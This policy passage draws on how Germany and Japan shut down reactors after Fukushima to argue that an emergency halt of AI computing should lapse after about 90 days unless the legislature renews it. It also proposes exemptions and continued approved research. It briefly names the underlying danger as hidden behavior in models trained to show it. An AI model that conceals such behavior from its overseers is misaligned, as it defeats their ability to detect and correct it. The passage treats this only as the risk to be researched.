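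Germany and Japan shut down nuclear reactors in very different ways after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Within days, German authorities ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to close for three months. None reopened, because parliament withdrew their right to operate that summer. A court later ruled that the order against one plant, Biblis, had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a chance to respond first. In Japan, operators closed reactors one by one for routine inspections and could not get approval to restart them. Except for two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015, after a new regulator had written stricter standards.

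Germany's deadline forced a decision within months, though it did not guarantee that the reactors would reopen. Japan had no deadline, and its reactor owners waited more than four years. A general halt of AI computing should therefore lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the legislature votes to renew it. If five sites the size of Abilene stopped for that long, the idle chips alone would cost about $17 billion, so no single official should have the power to extend the halt.

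The halt could lapse while the danger remains. To reduce that risk, the government should publish at the start what researchers have to find out, such as how to reliably detect the hidden behavior in models trained to show it. Developers that don't use the suspect method could apply for an exemption. The order would also have to let researchers keep running approved experiments on some of the chips, because they can't solve the problem with every cluster switched off.
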